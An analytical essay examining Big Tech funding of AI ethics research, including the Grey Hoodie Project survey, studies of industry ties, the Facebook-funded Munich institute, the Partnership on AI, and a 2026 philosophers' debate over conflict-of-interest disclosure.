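"The Grey Hoodie Project" checked whether each person had ever received a grant or award from Big Tech. It then checked for any financial tie, including past jobs, internships, consulting and funding for graduate study. Many people had published too little about their funding to be classified, so the table gives ranges. The low end of each range assumes that none of these people had a tie, and the high end assumes that all of them did.

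| Faculty | Direct funding, where known | Possible range | Any financial tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
| With an AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

Abdalla and Abdalla overstate their result when they write that a majority of AI ethics faculty, 58 per cent, "are looking to Big Tech for money". The figure leaves out 16 of the 49 researchers, and the share among all 49 could be as low as 39 per cent. The 58 per cent figure also counts grants from any point in a career, so some of these researchers may not have sought company money for years.

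The survey does not show that companies singled out ethics researchers either. The same share of AI faculty in general, 58 per cent, had direct funding. Ethics researchers were more likely to have a tie of any kind, at 97 per cent against 88 per cent, but in a group of 33 that difference is about three people. More likely, Big Tech funds a great deal of computer science, and the computer scientists who write about ethics have had much the same careers as their colleagues.

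A financial tie to a company creates a conflict of interest but does not show that a researcher's work is biased. "The Grey Hoodie Project" did not compare what researchers with and without company money had written. Researchers have made that comparison for tobacco, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. A similar study of AI ethics could test whether people with company grants are less likely to recommend binding rules. It would also need to include the philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who work on the subject, because the Grey Hoodie survey left them out.

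The Abdallas separately examined commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. Keyword searches found 68 pieces published after 2015. They removed those by the journals' own journalists and kept the 17 that dealt with both AI and its effects on society. Ten of the 17 (59 per cent) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. The sample is small, and an article counted even if only one of several authors had such a tie. A 2025 study of AI funding overstates the finding, citing it as 59 per cent of papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

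### A comparison meant to provoke

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to their study and to its comparison with Big Tobacco. The four elite universities they examined cannot represent all of academia. Most people think that technology companies, unlike cigarette makers, have done more good than harm. Showing that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy is also much harder than showing that smoking has killed someone. Researchers can buy cigarettes to study, but they may need Facebook's permission to study its algorithms.

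The Abdallas kept the comparison because of how colleagues reacted to early drafts. Well-meaning academics could not see how funding might sway research and thought peer review would protect them. Mentioning tobacco produced a "negative gut reaction", after which readers engaged more critically with the argument. The brothers have a good answer on peer review that does not depend on this reaction. Medicine and public health also had peer review but did not treat it as a remedy for tobacco money. Using tobacco to provoke readers is harder to defend. People recoil from tobacco funding largely because the companies lied about a product that kills, and the Abdallas do not claim to have proved anything comparable about technology companies.

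The paper first appeared online in October 2020, and a NeurIPS workshop accepted it that December. VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* reports that Rediet Abebe, who was about to join Berkeley's faculty, said at the same conference that she would refuse money from Google. She acknowledged that one person might keep funding and work separate, but thought that when many people take money from one source, "there's going to be a communal shift" towards work that serves that source.

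Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Mohamed Abdalla has consistently insisted that he is not questioning anyone's integrity. He interned at Google in 2017, and one of his funders, the Vector Institute, got about a third of its money from industry. He would count as having a tie under his own survey's rules, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he could not assume he had escaped that tie's influence.

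### What the brothers recommend

"The Grey Hoodie Project" mainly proposes that universities consider moving AI ethics out of computer science, much as bioethics is no longer part of biology or medicine, and that they require anyone who claims to study the effects of Big Tech's products on society to be financially independent of those companies. Companies could still fund technical research. Disclosure would not be enough, because it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it.

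In the meantime they ask for some smaller steps:

- Every researcher should publish a full record of funding and past affiliations.
- Universities should state whether, and for what, their researchers may take Big Tech money.
- The field should discuss whether work on ethics and fairness can accept outside funding at all.
- Computer scientists should seek out people who disagree with them.

The Abdallas acknowledge that researchers who cut their ties with a company may lose access to the systems they want to study. The brothers want the law to force companies to open those systems to unaffiliated academics, so their proposal depends on legislation as well as on universities.

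The first university to refuse company money also loses it to other universities. Mohamed Abdalla suggested to Williams that a central body could manage industry funding for elite universities, though he doubted it would happen. The Council for Tobacco Research likewise stood between the tobacco companies and the scientists, but the companies' lawyers still picked the projects. A central body would help only if the companies had no part in choosing what it funded.

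### Later measurements

Researchers have since looked for industry influence on a larger scale. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of mechanisms by which companies shape AI regulation to serve their own interests.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses their acknowledgements to identify funders. The data end in 2022 and exclude NeurIPS. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The company-funded shares are far below the Abdallas' 58 per cent because they count papers that acknowledge company money, while the Abdallas counted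 people who had received some during their careers.

Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 and 2 per cent of the other two groups, but this comparison is unfair because the citation threshold differed between groups. They calculated the percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

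The medians are sounder, but they do not show that the money caused the citations. Companies publish widely used software and datasets, which other researchers have to cite. The correlation between type of funding and citations was also weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

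Their title also refers to "greater insularity". To measure this, they calculated the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracted the average share of citations to such papers across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. The equivalent differences for publicly funded and unfunded papers were larger, so the results do not support the idea that company-funded research is unusually insular. The evidence on subject matter is slightly more suggestive, as company-funded papers drew 77 per cent of their citations from ten fields, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for those with none.

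Counts based on acknowledgements leave out funding that researchers don't mention. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, while a search of a large database found 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers, the gap between them is not a rate of non-disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. The team's guess is that researchers see these ties as irrelevant to their work, and it does not think they are hiding anything.

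Bak-Coleman and colleagues also explain how funding could skew a field without anyone behaving badly. In "industrial selection", a company supports scientists whose methods or interests already suit it and then leaves them alone. The money helps those scientists publish, win promotion and become editors. In "industrial distraction", a company pays for sound research on other causes of a problem, as Coca-Cola did with studies of exercise and obesity. A social media company might prefer studies of why users share false stories to studies of how its own design spreads them. Research partnerships can also improve a company's image, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare some of them to greenwashing.

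Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, then looked for signs of this in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. This test is stricter than the Abdallas' in that it excludes older ties, but looser in that it counts writing a paper with a company's employee.

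Forty-nine per cent of the papers had such a tie, but readers could have found one from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit and correct what they have published. The support was also very concentrated. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration.

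The researchers sorted the papers into five topics. If companies had no effect on what people study, ties to companies should be about equally common in each. The rate was close to average in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, and unusually high in work on how people share misinformation. Ties were unusually rare in work on the platforms' own dynamics, where research seems most likely to reveal harm from a company's design.

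Agenda influence would produce that pattern, which is better evidence than a count of ties to companies, although it comes from social media research rather than AI ethics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether company money changed what researchers wanted to study or went to people who already had those interests. Funding people who already had those interests could still skew a field if the money let them do more than they otherwise would have. If they would have done the same work on public grants, the companies changed very little.

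## AI ethics centres paid for by technology companies, and the dispute over safeguards

Emails, public statements and a leaked contract help show who decides how the money is used at three AI ethics ventures that began between 2016 and 2019. Counting researchers' ties to companies does not show this. Facebook paid for an institute in Munich, technology investors and foundations paid for a fund at MIT and Harvard, and five companies founded the Partnership on AI.

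### Facebook and the Technical University of Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced a grant of $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* described the money as a gift "without further specifications". EuroTech Universities, a network that includes TUM, called it a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations".

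Facebook's announcement left the company slightly more room for involvement. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela called the institute independent but wrote that Facebook would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals". An advisory board with members from universities, civil society and industry would help identify research questions.

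The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, defended the grant in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said that the institute had it in writing that it was "entirely free" to choose its research, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. The money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook to win a second grant. Lütge thus denied that the grant would give Facebook influence over the research agenda, but he accepted that it might improve the company's reputation and saw nothing wrong with that if the research made algorithms fairer or safer.

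Outsiders could not check that denial, because the contract was confidential. In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the contract's wording. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019) records the reply that the science ministry did not have the text. The ministry still ruled out any influence by Facebook, citing what the university had told it.

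German newspapers eventually reported parts of the contract. Facebook could stop paying at any time after the first instalment, and the university needed Facebook's written approval to replace Lütge as director.

Neither clause let Facebook pick projects. But the right to stop paying weakens Lütge's point about temporary posts, because an institute that could lose its next instalment has a reason every year to avoid annoying the funder. The clause about the director gave Facebook a say in who would set the agenda. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he said that governments should approach regulation with caution and that he favoured "ethical guidelines first". He may well have held these views long before he met anyone from Facebook, but a company that can keep a director whose views suit it has little need to interfere afterwards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this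 process industrial selection.

The evidence that the grant improved Facebook's standing is mostly press coverage. The German news site Netzpolitik, on its page *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, called the grant a successful piece of marketing. Its reporter Chris Köver pointed out that major German news outlets had immediately covered Facebook's commitment to ethics, which made the €6.6 million grant a fairly cheap image campaign. But much of the coverage also discussed whether the institute could be independent, so the publicity may have helped Facebook less than Köver supposed.

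The institute (IEAI) opened officially in October 2019, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019). It later awarded more than €1.3 million to seven projects. It lists their topics as including AI in education, law, mining and city infrastructure, and the effect of AI on behaviour. Only the last of these sounds close to Facebook's business. This selection could reflect a funder's influence, but it could equally reflect the interests of a technical university whose engineers work on mines and traffic. The institute now describes its supporters as corporate partners, research agencies, the university and the Bavarian government.

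### The fund at MIT and Harvard

The $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund had no company among its main donors. Starting in 2017, Joi Ito, who later resigned from MIT over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, used the fund to finance projects through the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) reports that most of the money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. The article also names the Knight Foundation as a major supporter and discloses that Omidyar funds The Intercept.

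The fund had other ties to the companies. Its first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. The fund helped create a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote the Intercept article, spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group. Ochigame and three colleagues thought the fund's money freed the Media Lab to defy the technology companies, and in December 2018 they urged Ito to do so by leaving the Partnership on AI.

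### The Partnership on AI

Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It describes itself as a "multistakeholder body", and its members have included universities, the Media Lab and campaigning groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The dispute at the Media Lab began with a California law that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to estimate which defendants were too risky to release before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on the law. Ochigame's group had concluded from its research that courts should not use these tools at all, but the draft statement treated the problem as solvable with better data and design. One colleague wrote in an email, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI".

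The objections had some effect. The final version noted that many experts think no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and explains that it was easy to make because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold such tools for pretrial decisions. But that also makes it harder to explain the draft as an attempt to protect sales. The companies may have cared about the precedent, since a ban on one kind of algorithm could encourage bans on facial recognition, which they did sell. The staff may also have preferred reforming the tools to abolishing them.

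Ito privately agreed with much of the criticism. He told the hedge-fund billionaire David Siegel that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ito was describing Siegel as a potential funder at the time, and Ochigame often saw him raise moral concerns with executives he was also asking for money. A fund without company donors was evidently not enough to make its recipients independent while they hoped for company money.

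Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

### Ochigame's argument

The Intercept article uses these episodes to support a broader argument:

1. Technology companies wanted to avoid legal restrictions on controversial products such as facial recognition.
2. "Ethical AI" offered voluntary principles and technical adjustments in place of those restrictions.
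3. Universities that worked on "ethical AI" with the companies made this alternative look legitimate.

Ochigame concludes that the promotion of ethical AI was a "strategic lobbying effort" that used academia to legitimise itself.

The premise about restrictions is well supported if it means that companies resisted bans and tight limits. They had less reason to resist binding rules in general. Ochigame distinguishes between no regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and rules that curb or ban a product. Companies tended to accept either of the first two. Microsoft, for instance, lobbied in Washington state for a facial recognition law that would require tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer such rules to none, because they can afford specialised compliance teams more easily than small rivals can.

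Ochigame relies heavily on timing to support the premise about ethical AI. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Microsoft and IBM each faced a scandal over data or government contracts, and each published ethical principles or a tool for detecting bias. The sequence is suggestive, but Microsoft published its principles in January, five months before its contract with US immigration enforcement became news. Companies that took the problems seriously might also have published principles that year.

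Ochigame has more direct evidence of corporate influence on the research agenda in the case of Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She had long worried about discriminatory advertising. According to Ochigame, who interviewed her in 2017, she said that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because the company was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft apparently supported an interest she already had because it was useful to the company. Ochigame believes that Dwork's own motives were honest, and Microsoft declined to comment.

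The argument also assumes that companies benefit from universities' standing. Company announcements often cited research that the MIT and Harvard fund had supported, and Ochigame's colleagues feared that the Media Lab's membership served a "legitimating function" for the Partnership. This does not show that lawmakers were persuaded. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville all banned some uses of facial recognition in 2019, when the companies' ethics programmes were already well under way.

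Ochigame concedes that part of this research is "useful and nuanced", and gives most of the credit to humanities scholars and social scientists. This concession barely weakens the premise about standing, because good research makes a company look better than bad research does. It matters more to the argument about agenda influence. Ochigame claims that most well-funded work on ethical AI supports adjusting products over restricting them, but gives no count. Ochigame's own group reached the opposite conclusion about pretrial algorithms while working for Ito. In that case the research stayed critical, and the companies' preferences prevailed when the Partnership wrote its policy statement.

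Few of the people Ochigame criticised have replied. Neither Ito nor Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder and founding co-chair of the Partnership, responded to requests for comment. In a January 2019 meeting that Ochigame attended, both men discussed how AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Lütge, answering other critics, acknowledged to Times Higher Education that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to help them avoid regulation. He argued that Facebook was different because it had said it would accept government oversight.

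In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger also accused companies of funding research to stall real regulation by creating an illusion of action. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) put more of the blame on governments, arguing that cuts in public funding pushed universities towards industry and left AI ethics dependent on the companies it is supposed to hold to account. They add that a grant gives its recipients standing. Their own book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars. The grant's most valuable effect was the prestige that let them ask other scholars to contribute their time.

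### The open letter of 2026

Philosophers took up the question of safeguards in 2026, when Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, circulated an open letter to philosophy journals. O'Connor told *Science* that ties between industry and philosophy had grown greatly over five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, she and Callender write that Big Tech's money now reaches the field through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. They leave open whether industry has captured AI ethics, as some fear, but complain that philosophy has almost no norms for disclosing such ties, largely because it used to attract so little private money.

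The letter's signatories ask every philosophy journal to require authors to disclose ties that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. The list of ties, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, covers jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as non-financial ties such as unpaid consulting, special access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender published their post.

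The philosopher Victor Kumar replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay in Open Questions. He is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the industry, and he discloses that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund the essay. Kumar agrees that journals should require disclosure of funding, but he objects to the clause on personal relationships and to applying the rules to articles already in print.

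Kumar disagrees mainly about where the bias lies. He argues that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, including large literatures on biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation, unemployment and environmental damage. Philosophers have career reasons to write this way, since journals are more likely to publish articles that find problems with AI than articles that praise it, and grants go to people who identify ethical problems. Academics also have a personal grievance, because chatbots have made it harder to set essays and may lower the status of people who write for a living. Kumar thinks a few enthusiasts with company funding make this literature slightly more balanced.

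He also argues that other funders deserve more suspicion than Google. The Mellon Foundation, which by his account has a near monopoly on funding for the humanities, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. Kumar cites a report in *The Atlantic* in which academics described bending their research to fit that priority. He says disclosing a Mellon grant would do little to correct this, because most of the applicant's colleagues share the foundation's politics.

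Callender replied, in a comment under the post he wrote with O'Connor, that funded research can do harm even when it is a small part of a literature. Most of the money for the research linking smoking to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, yet the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. Fred Singer and a handful of other scientists had a similarly large effect on climate change denial. Companies can use a few favourable papers in congressional hearings, local commissions and the press. Kumar answered that he had been addressing the fear that industry was flooding the field, and that professional incentives distort philosophy more than industry funding does.

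Kumar and Callender are partly talking about different things. Kumar is concerned with what philosophers come to believe, and the balance of the whole literature matters for that. Callender is concerned with what companies can do with a paper outside philosophy, where one may be enough, as when Eric Schmidt used a single Google-funded paper for his letter to Congress.

Kumar's claim about the literature is plausible, but he does not support it with a count of articles. Even if he is right, a critical field can serve a company's interests. Research on biased facial recognition is critical of AI, but Ochigame complains that it directs attention to repairing the product instead of banning it. Kumar himself suggests that companies may fund work on existential risk from AI because it makes their technology seem historically powerful. The number of critical papers is therefore weak evidence about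 whether companies influence the research agenda. It would be better to examine which remedies the papers recommend, and whether company-funded authors recommend different ones.

### Checking an argument on the page

Philosophers have a reason to resist funding disclosure that scientists lack. A philosophical argument is supposed to be stated in full, so if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, it does not matter who paid the author. Readers of a medical trial, by contrast, have to trust that the researchers did not hide inconvenient data.

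Kumar accepts that funding cannot make a sound argument unsound, but he does not think this settles the matter. A company-funded author may spend pages on weak objections and a few sentences on strong ones, or claim more than the argument supports. A careful reader could catch some of this, but could not tell from one article which questions its author chose not to ask, or which other philosophers failed to get funding. For example, a company could pay for several sound papers arguing that life without work can still be meaningful, and together they could make mass unemployment seem less worrying than it should.

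A funding disclosure at the end of one of those papers would alert its readers but would not reveal the pattern across papers. If every journal required disclosure, researchers could count how many papers on each topic received company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to search public records to do this for social media research.

### Where disclosure should stop

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties of his own, signed the letter but worried about how far its demands might go. His main example was travel. Conference organisers routinely pay academics' fares, and he doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. He also asked whether he would have to report a trip if its sponsor were as controversial as Elon Musk, and whether it would matter that nearly everything he had written about Musk was critical.

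Lin pointed out that the case for disclosure could extend to religion and politics, which also bias people. *Science* already asks authors to declare personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. Lin suggested that journals begin with ties that people must already report by law or that academics already expect to declare, because he feared that governments or the public might misuse broader disclosures.

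O'Connor answered that industry differs from ordinary commitments because companies often enter academia to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that one could say the same of some churches and political parties. O'Connor's distinction also assumes that the product is dangerous, which is part of what AI ethics is meant to find out. It may be better to ask whether someone with a stake in the conclusion can reward the author for reaching it. A company can do so by renewing a grant, but there is no such reward when the only influence is the author's private beliefs. A foundation with a cause can also reward authors, which supports Kumar's view that the rules should cover all outside funders. He notes that the letter itself says they should.

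Callender declined to draw a fixed line on sponsored travel. Drug companies once flew doctors to the Bahamas, and he would be suspicious of lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii that were open only to opponents of regulation. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposed that each academic keep a public register of interests that articles could refer to. A trip that seemed irrelevant at the time would then be on record if the academic later wrote about the sponsor's business.

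### Disclosure or separation

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing that work. He was uneasy that O'Connor and Callender had called disclosure only a "first step", because their historical examples included journals that stopped reviewing tobacco-funded papers. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were asking for transparency and not "disassociation", though he thinks separation is justified in special cases such as tobacco.

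Kumar doubts that the demands would stop at disclosure. He argues that anyone who thinks AI companies resemble Philip Morris or Purdue Pharma would want the work to end and wouldn't be content with a line in the endnotes. He expects that some signatories do see AI companies that way, and that they might press journals to ban funded authors or might shun colleagues who had disclosed their funding. The letter proposes neither, as he admits, but it does say that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure".

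His logical point is good, and the Abdallas, who took the tobacco comparison seriously, did call for separation. But the comparison commits someone to separation only if AI companies are similarly harmful and similarly dishonest about the harm. Someone who thinks only that the companies have a financial interest in the results has a reason to want disclosure but no obvious reason to want a ban.

Neither remedy fits the earlier cases neatly. Facebook's funding of the Munich institute was already public, so a standard disclosure would have added nothing. The useful information was in the contract, which specified who could stop the funding and who could approve a new director. At the Media Lab, the ethics fund already had some separation from the companies, but Ito's hopes of raising money elsewhere and his membership of the Partnership kept him close to them. A strict rule would have had to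 cover those relationships too, and it might have ended his group's access to the executives, which was how Ochigame learned what they were saying.

Callender mentioned measures that go further than disclosure without banning industry funding. The University of California still allows researchers to take tobacco funding, but each grant triggers a special review. Universities could also reform their gift committees or set up an internal ethics board for industry grants. Such a body could read a contract like the Munich one before anyone signed it and remove the clause about the director.

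Some philosophy journals required disclosure before the letter. An editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied to O'Connor and Callender's post that the editors would consider the proposal before reopening submissions the following month.
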